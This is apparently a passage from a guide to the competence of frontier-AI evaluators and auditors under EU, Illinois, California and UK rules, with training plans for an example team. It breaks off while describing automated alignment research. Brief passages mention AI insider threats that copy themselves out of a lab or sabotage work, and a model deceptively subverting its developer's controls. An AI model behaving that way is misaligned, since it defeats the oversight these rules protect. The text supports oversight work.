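Companies choose whether to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

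A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signing brings a "presumption of conformity". The Commission claims only that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. A signatory with an unqualified evaluation team has therefore lost its easiest way to show compliance. If it has also broken the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

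Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's safety chapter requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. It gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
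- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it or from work with directly transferable knowledge.

The requirement applies to the team as a whole, so Elif can take part without any of these qualifications if her colleagues have them. The list is only indicative, so a lab can also argue that someone with a different background is qualified. The appendix covers the full assessment before a release, so the lighter tests that labs run during development don't have to meet its requirements.

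The same appendix requires the lab to give its team the resources it needs, including adequate computing power, engineers who can fix faulty tests and, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A file that lists the team's doctorates would be badly misleading if it left out that the team had only four days to do an evaluation.

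Appendix 3.5 also requires labs to use independent external evaluators. The evaluators must know the risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the lab's secrets. To count as independent, they can't depend on the lab financially, operationally or through its management.

The lab doesn't need external evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

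interface, a European think tank, had argued during the drafting for external assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. It expected a firm requirement to bring new evaluators into the market. The final Code has a search period of the same length, but only as an example. Some exception seems necessary while so few organisations can do this work. The weakness is that the lab judges who is adequately qualified, so a lab that doesn't want outsiders could reject every applicant. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, should therefore ask who applied and why the lab turned them down.

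### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's main requirements, including following its own safety policy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

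The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. A large accountancy firm that has never tested a model could probably satisfy this part of the statute by having hired a few people who have. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, shortens the requirement to competence including technical expertise, so a reader could think that the auditor itself has to be an expert.

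That makes some sense, because much of the audit compares what a lab did with what it promised. But someone also has to notice when a lab's tests are too weak to meet what it promised, and an auditor that has hired experts in the past may not have used any of them on this audit. The Act addresses this indirectly by requiring the auditor's report to list everyone involved, describe the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, so readers may be able to check whether anyone listed has ever evaluated a model.

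No state body approves the auditor beforehand. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the result. If a developer fails to have the required audit done, the state can penalise it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer the Act covers. The Act has no penalty for the auditor. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a court might have to decide whether an audit by an incompetent firm counts as an audit.

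### Registered auditors and verification organisations in California

California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026. One creates a public register, and the other lets the state designate organisations as expert.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an entry in a news organisation's database of state legislation, describes the register. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. For this purpose, an auditor is someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so a lab's own evaluators probably won't need to register.

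To register, an auditor gives the state its business details, the laws it audits under, any relevant certifications and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits a standard procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor declares all of this itself, and the law requires no exam or minimum qualification. The state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but people will probably still treat a registration number as a sign of quality.

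The law requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit", including any specialised expertise. The auditing firm decides whether its staff meet this requirement. The state may investigate if someone reports a violation, and can remove the firm from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

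A system that depends on complaints works badly because a lab has little reason to complain about an auditor who was too lenient. The auditor's employees are more likely to know about the leniency, and the law protects them if they report a violation. The state can also adopt stricter professional standards later.

Other provisions limit conflicts of interest. For example, a firm can't audit its own work, so a company that built a lab's test environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic, couldn't audit that environment. The auditor must also report any important evidence or access it lacked.

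Under an exemption, the law treats licensed accountants as meeting its competence and independence requirements if they follow their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountancy standards require competence, so an accountant may not accept work she can't do, but the board has no obvious way to judge whether she could recognise a test that failed to show what a model can do.

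The other law, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state a more active role. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation, which means the state recognises its expertise in assessing AI risks. The applicant must submit its proposed methods, qualifications that demonstrate its competence, and any documents the state needs to verify the application. By January 2028 the state must publish its criteria, and it has to consider whether the applicant employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". It must also write procedures for suspending or terminating an organisation's designation that cover false statements, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

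Nobody knows yet what "sufficient" will mean. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the state. The engineers understand the work, but their employers may later pay these organisations, so the state shouldn't let the engineers set the criteria alone.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, describes the scheme as voluntary, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, a court can consider an audit under one of the recognised standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier draft, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Dropping that presumption was sensible because nobody can yet tell how good the certifying organisations will be, but it gives labs less reason to hire one.

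The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a state commission to study whether to set up a framework for verification organisations and, if it recommends one, whether licensing them is feasible. The commission's report is due on 1 November 2026.

Illinois's audits start in the month when California's criteria are due, and a year before California's register opens, so the first auditors in Illinois will probably have no state designation. Labs will then have to judge their competence from past work.

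### The UK's planned profession and ISO/IEC 42006

The UK has started with the AI assurance profession. In 2025 the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which set out plans for a consortium of interested organisations. The consortium, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, plans a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support the certification or registration of individuals. Auditors will be able to use the framework as evidence of their competence only if it describes levels of skill and how to assess them, because a self-assessed checklist would add little to their CVs.

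ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company controls its use or development of AI. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems, which requires a certifier to set competence criteria for each job, assess its auditors against them, watch them at work and keep records. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. An accreditation body can check whether a certifier meets all these requirements and withdraw its accreditation if it doesn't.

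This is a much better check on auditors than self-declaration, but these auditors are judging a management system. They could correctly conclude that a lab has a sound procedure for cyber evaluations without knowing whether last month's evaluation found what the model could do. A lab should therefore present the audit certificate as evidence about its procedures and show separately that its evaluators can do their jobs.

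| Rules | Who must be competent | Evidence | Who checks | If competence is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.4 | Teams that test models | Degree, publications, evaluation methods, three years' work, or equivalents | The lab; the AI Office can ask for records | The lab may be unable to show that it complies with the AI Act |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | External evaluators | Knowledge of the risk, testing experience, information security | The lab; the AI Office can ask for records | The lab must look for others, or allow for the extra uncertainty |
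| Illinois SB 315 | The auditing firm | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring experts | The developer; the Attorney General can sue | The developer may face a penalty |
| California AB 1405 | The people on an audit, collectively | The firm's own statements and any certifications | The firm; the state can investigate complaints | The state can remove the firm from the register |
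| California SB 813 | Verification organisations | An application with supporting documents | The state | The state can refuse, suspend or end the designation |
| UK consortium | People who work in AI assurance | A planned skills framework | Not settled | No legal penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | The certifier's assessments of its auditors | The certifier and an accreditation body | The certifier can lose its accreditation |

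None of the rules that may legally bind labs and auditors requires anyone to watch staff do the work before trusting them with it.

### What a PhD or three years' experience misses

Suppose Dev, the biologist in the example team, has a PhD in virology, which is clearly one of the Code's indicative qualifications for biological risks. When the lab assessed him, however, he couldn't stop and report a run that had gone wrong. Ben, who is the best on the team at verifying isolation, might have no degree.

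A PhD is good evidence that someone can work on a hard problem for years and get experts to accept the result. These abilities help with designing a new test. A PhD is much weaker evidence that someone will check a supplier's network before every run or tell an impatient manager that a test result is worthless. The degree may also be old. Someone who wrote a thesis on language models in 2019 studied systems very different from the ones they would test now.

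Years of experience have a similar problem, because the same number of years can cover quite different work. Three years of breaking into companies' networks with their permission prepares a person for cyber evaluations far better than three years of writing security policies, but both might count as experience in a relevant field.

The hiring research suggests how little years alone may reveal. Sackett and colleagues estimated a validity of .07 for job experience and .33 for work samples. Suppose a regulator approves the half of all evaluators who do best on one of these measures, and that the measure and job performance follow a bivariate normal distribution. The share of approved evaluators who are also in the better half by performance is

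$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where r is the validity. This gives 52 percent for years of experience and 61 percent for a work sample, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Code because these estimates come from ordinary jobs, and a three-year minimum is different from preferring the most experienced half. People probably learn fastest at the start, so a minimum that keeps out complete beginners may be more useful than we would expect from the 52 percent figure. But faster early learning is a poor reason to prefer someone with eight years of experience to someone with four.

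Legislators still have good reasons to use degrees and years of experience. An official can verify a degree in a few minutes, whereas a work sample needs a test environment and an examiner who understands it. Two officials will agree on whether someone has a PhD, and a lab can find out in advance whether its team qualifies. The Illinois Act's phrase, "demonstrated competence", is closer to what matters, but a developer may not learn what it requires until the Attorney General objects to its auditor.

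The strongest reason is that labs can't easily manipulate a degree. If the law accepted any practical test, a lab in a hurry could write an easy one and pass everybody. The Code's allowance for equivalent experience is valuable because it lets in people like Ben, but it already carries some of this risk because the lab decides what is equivalent.

Another approach is to state the required knowledge and skills directly. *Technical Competence Requirements* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, does this under separate headings for information security, conformity assessment and evaluation skills. A list like this gives assessors more relevant criteria than a diploma does, but someone still has to check whether staff meet them.

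A reasonable compromise would be to keep the Code's qualifications as a first screen and add a recent practical test in which someone outside the lab chooses the faults. Because there are only 5 to 15 companies, an outside body could prepare new faults every few months without enormous expense. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, so there may soon be a chance to add the test.

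### An evidence file for one cyber evaluation

The Code doesn't require a lab to keep its evidence in one place. A signatory has to keep track of the main decisions in its risk assessment, but may wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it. If the office asks in 2030 about a test from 2028, Chloe may have left and nobody may remember why Elif was on duty. The lab should therefore put the file together as the evaluation finishes.

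Suppose the example team tests a model for cyber capabilities in spring 2028, when both the Code and the Illinois audits will apply. Dev takes no part. The first page of the file matches each legal requirement to a document. The second lists the people who did the work:

| Person | Work on this evaluation | Background | Recent assessment | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Chose the attacks; worked nights | Six years of security testing | Stopped a staged incident and reported it within 20 minutes | Ben directed the work to bring out the model's capabilities |
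| Ben | Verified isolation; adapted the model's tools and prompts | No degree; five years as a network engineer | Found eight of eight planted connections | Chloe rewrote his part of the report |
| Chloe | Read trajectories; wrote the report | PhD in machine learning | Caught all four false conclusions in an AI-written report and accepted five of the six sound ones | Amara reviewed the logs of every attack |
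| Elif | Ran tests during the day | First job; none of the Code's listed qualifications | Made three sound isolation checks under supervision | Worked only with Ben in the building |

The background column is enough to answer the Code's questions about the team, because Amara, Ben and Chloe together have both the technical expertise and the knowledge of cyberattacks. The assessment column is more useful for judging whether they could do the work. The last column shows that somebody else covered each person's weaknesses, which would not be clear from a set of CVs.

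Behind these two pages, the lab keeps the records that support them:

- the entrustment committee's decisions, with dates and reasons
- the duty rota and the isolation check for each run
- the time, computing power and versions of the model that the team asked for, and what it received
- the external evaluators' qualifications, their contract and the share of their income that comes from the lab
- mistakes by members of the team, and what the lab did about them.

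The income figure matters because the Code rules out financial dependence without setting a limit. A firm that earns 5 percent of its income from the lab is far less dependent on it than one that earns 60 percent. If the lab found no external evaluator, the file should contain the public call, the list of applicants and the reason for each rejection.

The record of mistakes might include an entry that Amara missed an open connection in January, went back to supervised work, and regained her permission after finding four planted ones. A lab may be tempted to leave this out. But if four very good evaluators each find 95 percent of planted connections and each face eight of them, the chance that nobody misses any is

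$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

A perfect record is therefore possible, but an auditor who sees one should ask whether the faults were too easy to find.

The file should include formal assessments but not practice exercises, for the same reason that a lab keeps training assessments separate from pay. Each person should be able to read their own entry and have errors corrected.

An auditor shouldn't rely on examples that the lab has picked. She can start by comparing the whole rota with the committee's decisions, to see whether anyone worked alone without permission. Suppose this happened on 3 of 60 night shifts. If she checks ten shifts at random, her chance of finding at least one of the three is

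$$1 - \frac{50 \times 49 \times 48}{60 \times 59 \times 58} \approx 0.43$$

Comparing all 60 in a spreadsheet takes a few minutes and finds every one if the rota is accurate. Door records or computer log-ins can help check the rota.

The auditor can then choose one person from the table and watch them check an environment they haven't seen before, which takes an afternoon. If she can't tell whether the check was done well, she may not be qualified for the audit herself. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to copy materials or take notes, so she should agree with the developer beforehand on how she will record what she sees.

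The lab also has legal reasons to keep the file accurate. In Illinois, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its safety policy. If the lab promises in that policy that only qualified staff run evaluations, the rota is the obvious evidence of whether it kept the promise. The same law protects an employee like Elif, whose job includes assessing these risks, if she has reasonable cause to believe her lab has violated it and tells the Attorney General.

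The lab should keep the file for the longer of two required retention periods, because a description of an evaluation is hard to judge without evidence about the people who ran it. The Code requires labs to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

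## Training frontier lab staff from the framework

That evidence file shows that Elif may run cyber tests only while Ben is in the building. If the lab wants her to work alone at night, or wants Dev on duty at all, someone has to teach them the skills the gap matrix shows they lack.

Nuclear power stations turn competency gaps into courses using a standard five-step method, the systematic approach to training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explained in an older guidebook that the industry no longer accepted training programmes based only on experience. Koželj (2011), of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, describes the newer approach as a logical progression from identifying the tasks in a job to carrying out and evaluating the training.

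| Step | What the trainer takes from the competency framework | What the trainer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The standard, and so the size of each person's gap | Why the gap exists, and whether training would close it |
| Design | What the learner must be able to do at the end, and how well | The order of topics, the setting and the time allowed |
| Development | The knowledge, skill and attitude to practise | The exercises, such as where to hide an open connection |
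| Implementation | What level a teacher needs | Who teaches, when, and who does the teacher's usual work |
| Evaluation | The standard for judging the learner | Whether the course made the difference, and whether the work is now safer |

Suppose Ben is teaching Elif to verify isolation. He finds that she can run the team's standard checks but doesn't know where to look in a supplier's equipment. He then writes an objective: "Given an unfamiliar environment and three hours, she finds every route to an outside network and records how she tested it." He chose the three-hour limit himself because the framework doesn't set one. He should write the final test before he plans any lessons, or he will probably teach whatever he most enjoys explaining. Next he builds practice environments, tries them on Amara, and lets Elif work through them.

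The last step is easy to skip because by then everyone is busy again. ICTP, a physics research centre in Trieste, teaches that the process isn't complete without it. But a lab doesn't need all five steps for every small gap. The nuclear industry uses a graded approach, putting more effort into training where mistakes would do more harm (IAEA, *Use of a graded approach*, 2025). Dev's inability to stop a run warrants all five steps, whereas a new chart template needs only an email.

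The IAEA's *Systematic Approach to Training for Nuclear Facility Personnel* (2021) says the approach has proved effective over decades. The IAEA promotes the method, and its claim is a judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison. The main reason to copy the method is that it forces a trainer to state what a course is for.

### When training is the wrong remedy

According to the IAEA, the process often reveals that a facility needs to improve its procedures, equipment or organisation. A lab should look for such problems before it pays for a course. In 1970, the American training specialists Robert Mager and Peter Pipe suggested asking whether an employee could do the task if her life depended on it. If she could, she already has the skill, and something else is stopping her.

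Incentives may explain why a staff member doesn't report faults. Suppose Amara reports faults promptly in exercises but reports none in the month before a launch, when the whole team's bonus depends on the release date. The lab should change the bonus, because teaching her about integrity would be insulting and useless. Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's Code includes incentives that encourage staff to assess risks without bias among its examples of a healthy risk culture.

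Time pressure and bad tools can make staff look careless. If a monitor produces 200 alerts a night and each takes three minutes to examine, an evaluator on an eight-hour shift would need ten hours to examine them all. She will start dismissing alerts unread, however well the lab has trained her. The lab has to make the monitor more accurate or put a second person on the shift.

A lack of authority is the easiest cause to fix, at least in principle. If Elif needs a manager's permission to stop a run and the manager is asleep, recognizing the problem faster helps her very little. The competency statements already let people at every level stop a run, so the lab only has to follow them.

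People sometimes blame their tools when the problem is their own skill, so the trainer should check. A simple way is to give someone the same task on a quiet afternoon, with working tools and explicit permission to stop. If she does it well, the lab should change the conditions; otherwise, she needs training. This would have been a good way to find out why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. Often poor conditions and lack of skill are both to blame. The lab should then fix the conditions first, because people soon stop using a skill that their job gives them no time for.

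### Five groups of staff

The courses a person needs depend more on what their decisions can affect than on their job title, which is also a poor guide to their role. For example, a recruiter who has no control over model releases could still hire a spy. The table gives a starting curriculum for each group.

| Group | Competencies | Method | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Recognises and reports a possible insider threat; knows which promises in the safety policy affect her own work | A one-hour briefing with real cases | Reports a staged request for improper access within a day |
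| Engineers who train and deploy models | Recognises a change that calls for a new evaluation; checks that safeguards still work after an update; restores the previous version | Supervised practice on real changes | Sorts ten past changes correctly; reverses a faulty update within the time limit |
| Evaluators | Verifies isolation; reads trajectories; stops and reports a run | Simulation, then supervised work | Finds planted connections; stops the runs that leave their scope and lets the others continue |
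| Security staff and incident responders | Contains an incident without destroying evidence; works out who must hear about it and by when | Drills, some of them unannounced | Contains a staged incident and sends accurate notices before the deadlines |
| Executives and board members | Recognises when a report is too weak to support a release; responds well to bad news; knows who can stop a launch | An exercise based on an old release decision | Asks for more testing when the evidence is weak, and doesn't when it is sound |

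Staff who belong to two groups need both curricula. For example, an engineer who sometimes runs evaluations must first meet the evaluators' standard.

The briefing for everyone should be short. In a company of 3,000 people, a one-hour briefing takes 3,000 hours of staff time, and most of those people will never be involved in a dangerous decision.

Executives are the hardest group to train because few people at a lab can tell the head of research that she has failed. They also do the most damage if they handle safety findings badly, since one angry reaction to a delayed launch can undo a year of telling evaluators to speak up. To test them, an outside assessor could give each director one of two reports on the same model, with identical conclusions but based on either four or twenty days of testing. If directors who get the four-day report approve the release as readily as the others, they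 haven't learned to judge the evidence behind a report's conclusions. The assessor should also privately ask an evaluator who has brought a director bad news whether she would do it again.

### What labs must teach and what they promise

Companies that sign the EU Code agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's examples of such a culture include suitable incentives, leaders explaining the company's safety policy to staff, and anonymous surveys showing that staff understand the policy, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. These are only examples, so signatories don't have to reach any particular survey score. Such surveys are weak evidence of understanding, because people who have misread a policy may sincerely say they understand it. A lab would learn more by asking staff a question with a right answer, such as which test result would stop the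 next release.

Under Appendix 4.4, which is more direct, signatories agree to train people to recognise and report insider threats, though the Code doesn't specify the hours, content or pass mark. Its definition of an insider threat includes AI models as well as people, so a course that covers only disgruntled employees and industrial spies would leave out a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab or sabotage its work. Appendix 4.5 adds periodic integrity tests of staff, which a lab could use to find out whether the training worked.

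Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to far more companies but now requires less. It used to require providers and users of AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development of AI literacy". Companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators made the change because they were worried about the burden on smaller firms, a concern that hardly applies to a frontier lab.

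The change makes little difference to our evaluator, because Article 4 probably never covered most of her work. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 4 applies more clearly to her colleagues who run the lab's public chatbot.

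To teach the law, a trainer can start with *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a short reference for lab staff that METR published in January. It summarises the Californian and EU rules. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so engineers who see the policy as public relations need to know that it is binding. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU's Code, the limit is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

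Incident-reporting rules are good material for exercises. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Friday that a model has broken into a real company's server. If the lab treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach, the AI Office must receive the first report by Wednesday. Incident responders should be able to work out that deadline. The evaluator only needs to tell the incident contact within the hour, and memorising the rest would waste her time. However, she does need to know one exception. In California, a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls can cause a reportable incident, but Kodama and Chen point out that deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

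Staff also need to know how to report a danger without going through their manager. In California, employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks can take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. Kodama and Chen recommend talking to a lawyer before reporting. Their reference predates the Illinois audit law and California's laws on auditors, so a trainer would have to add those.

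The labs' own promises about training are harder to find. METR identified nine common elements in the twelve published safety policies, and staff training isn't one of them, though individual policies may still mention it. In version 2.2 of its policy, for instance, Anthropic promised exercises to prepare for incidents such as a breach involving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The isolation checks that Anthropic now asks of outside testers will presumably require some training too. But frontier labs don't seem to publish what their evaluators study, how many hours they train, or how many meet the standard, so outsiders can't tell how rigorous a promised exercise is.

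### What training changes

People often call a course a success because participants enjoyed it. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, proposed in 1959 that course evaluators look at four things.

| Level | Question | Evidence for a course on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did people like it? | Feedback forms |
| Learning | Can they do it in a test? | Planted connections found in a practice environment |
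| Behaviour | Do they do it at work? | Share of ordinary runs that begin with a complete check |
| Outcomes | Is the work safer? | Number of models that reach outside systems |

Outcomes matter most, but a lab that has one serious incident a year would need many years to notice an improvement, so staff behaviour is usually the best thing it can measure.

There is unusually good evidence on how security training affects behaviour, and most of it is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, which sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The trial randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, employees who clicked the link in an email saw an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page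 that was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8 percent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 percent of the trained groups. The gap is about 1.7 percentage points, or one click prevented for every 59 emails. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about holiday policy. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than the training. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

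Many users spent too little time on the training to learn much from it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and under 24 percent of users formally completed the material. Those who finished the interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a phishing link later, but perhaps only because careful people are more likely to finish. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reproduced the disappointing result at large scale. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training could even leave employees confused or overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of that study, people who received only a warning about the consequences of clicking did as well as people who received training.

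These results are a good reason not to rely on a web page, but they don't show that training in general fails. Medical researchers have tested much more demanding training. In 2009, Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues reported on junior doctors who learned to insert a catheter into a large vein by practising on a simulator until they met a fixed standard. Bloodstream infections in their intensive care unit fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The study compared one unit before and after the training, so something else may have contributed, but infections remained common in another unit at the same hospital.

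The evidence on teamwork training is mixed. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet done so. Deaths after surgery fell by 18 percent in the trained hospitals and 7 percent in the others. The programme also introduced checklists and a year of coaching, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from the teaching. A randomised trial in maternity wards by Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) found no effect on harm to mothers and babies, although the trained hospitals began emergency caesareans faster. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of teamwork training for aviation crews. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the researchers couldn't establish whether flying became safer.

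Verifying isolation is probably more like inserting a catheter than avoiding phishing. The evaluator knows when she is doing it, the steps are fairly clear, and an examiner can see at once whether she has missed a connection. It is therefore reasonable to have her practise until she meets a standard. Teaching her to read trajectories is less certain to work, because the most important faults may look unlike anything she practised on.

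The closest example from AI is a competency-based ethics course, which so far has no evidence above the lowest level. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes eleven pilot sessions with 432 participants, including one session with 250 engineering students and another with 15 AI researchers and engineers. In three hours, participants identify the ethical problems in a fictional project, match them to standard requirements, and choose up to eight remedies from a long list. The organisers kept feedback informal and didn't measure learning, so it is unknown whether the course makes anyone better at the work.

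The pilots are still useful for designing exercises. Prégent and Grinbaum noticed that technical experts sometimes focused on one striking problem and overlooked the rest. An evaluator could easily do the same with a trajectory, so a trainer should include a second, less noticeable fault alongside an obvious one. Limiting participants to eight remedies also made them argue about priorities, which they had avoided when they could pick dozens.

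### A twelve-week plan for the example team

The plan covers the three gaps that training can close: stopping and reporting for Dev, isolation for Elif, and writing for decision-makers, which Ben will take on.

| Weeks | Who | Practice | Hours each | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | Work through the published account of a 2026 incident, then stop and report a simulated run | 4 | None |
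| 2 | Dev | Watch six simulated runs, four of which leave their scope | 10 | A security engineer shows him three new runs. He stops the two bad ones and reports within the hour. |
| 3–5 | Dev and Elif | Check twelve practice environments, with fewer hints each week | 18 | Dev completes the standard checks on a familiar environment. Elif finds a connection in an unfamiliar one. |
| 6–8 | Elif | Check six real environments, two of them a supplier's, under Ben's supervision | 24 | Ben repeats each check and records what she missed. |
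| 6–8 | Ben | Rewrite two old reports, then draft a current one with Chloe's comments | 12 | An executive reads the draft and can say what the model did and how sure the team is. |
| 9–10 | Elif | Read eight trajectories, three of them faulty, and explain her decisions to Chloe | 12 | Amara picks three new ones, and Elif decides whether each run can continue. |
| 11 | All five | Take part in an evening drill while a colleague plays an impatient manager | 4 | An incident responder from another team marks each person. |
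| 12 | Elif | Search for eight planted connections and handle a staged incident without warning | 10 | The entrustment committee decides whether she can work alone. |

Dev is trained first so that he can go on duty, and the drill in week 11 tests whether he still remembers the training. Someone other than the teacher gives any sign-off that requires an independent judgement. Ben's records from weeks 6 to 8 go to the committee as evidence.

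The learners spend 144 hours in total. Teaching, planting faults and assessing may take about as long again, bringing the total to roughly 290 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. That is a lot of time for five people, but the one-hour briefing takes about ten times as much staff time at a company of 3,000. If a launch falls in the middle, the lab should postpone the remaining weeks instead of squeezing them in, because Elif won't learn much from a supervised check if Ben is answering messages about the release.

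To find out whether the course works, the lab has to test people before it starts. Suppose Elif finds four of eight planted connections in week 2 and seven of eight in week 12. The result looks convincing, but she found 11 of the 16 altogether, and if those 11 had fallen at random between the two tests, she would have found at least seven in the second about 14 percent of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{11}{7}\binom{5}{1} + \binom{11}{8}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{16}{8}} = \frac{1815}{12870} \approx 0.14$$

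If three learners all improved by the same amount, the probability would be about 0.6 percent. A lab that trains one or two evaluators a year should therefore pool its results with other labs before it draws conclusions about the course. The committee can decide about Elif sooner, because it only has to judge whether she now meets the standard. She missed one connection, so the committee would plant four more.

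Her skill may also fade. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, people's gains on security quizzes disappeared after one to five months. The lab could plant a connection in her ordinary work three months after the course and another after six. If she finds the first but misses the second, the next refresher should come sooner.

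## Keeping the framework current as skills change

Some of what Elif learns in her twelve-week course may be out of date by the time she finishes. In late 2025, some teams at frontier labs told MATS that their ways of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards having AI agents build whole features unaided. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

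Those are impressions from 23 interviews, but Anthropic's figures are consistent with them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on itself, and it sells Claude. It concedes that the amount of code each engineer merges, which has risen eightfold since 2024, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let people produce about four times as much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, mentions research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

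*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk.

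### AI agents that do safety research

The most direct evidence about safety work comes from an experiment with automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to make models behave as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failings in small open models, including deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief).

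Five agents worked on each failing in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote it up before it had any results of its own. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

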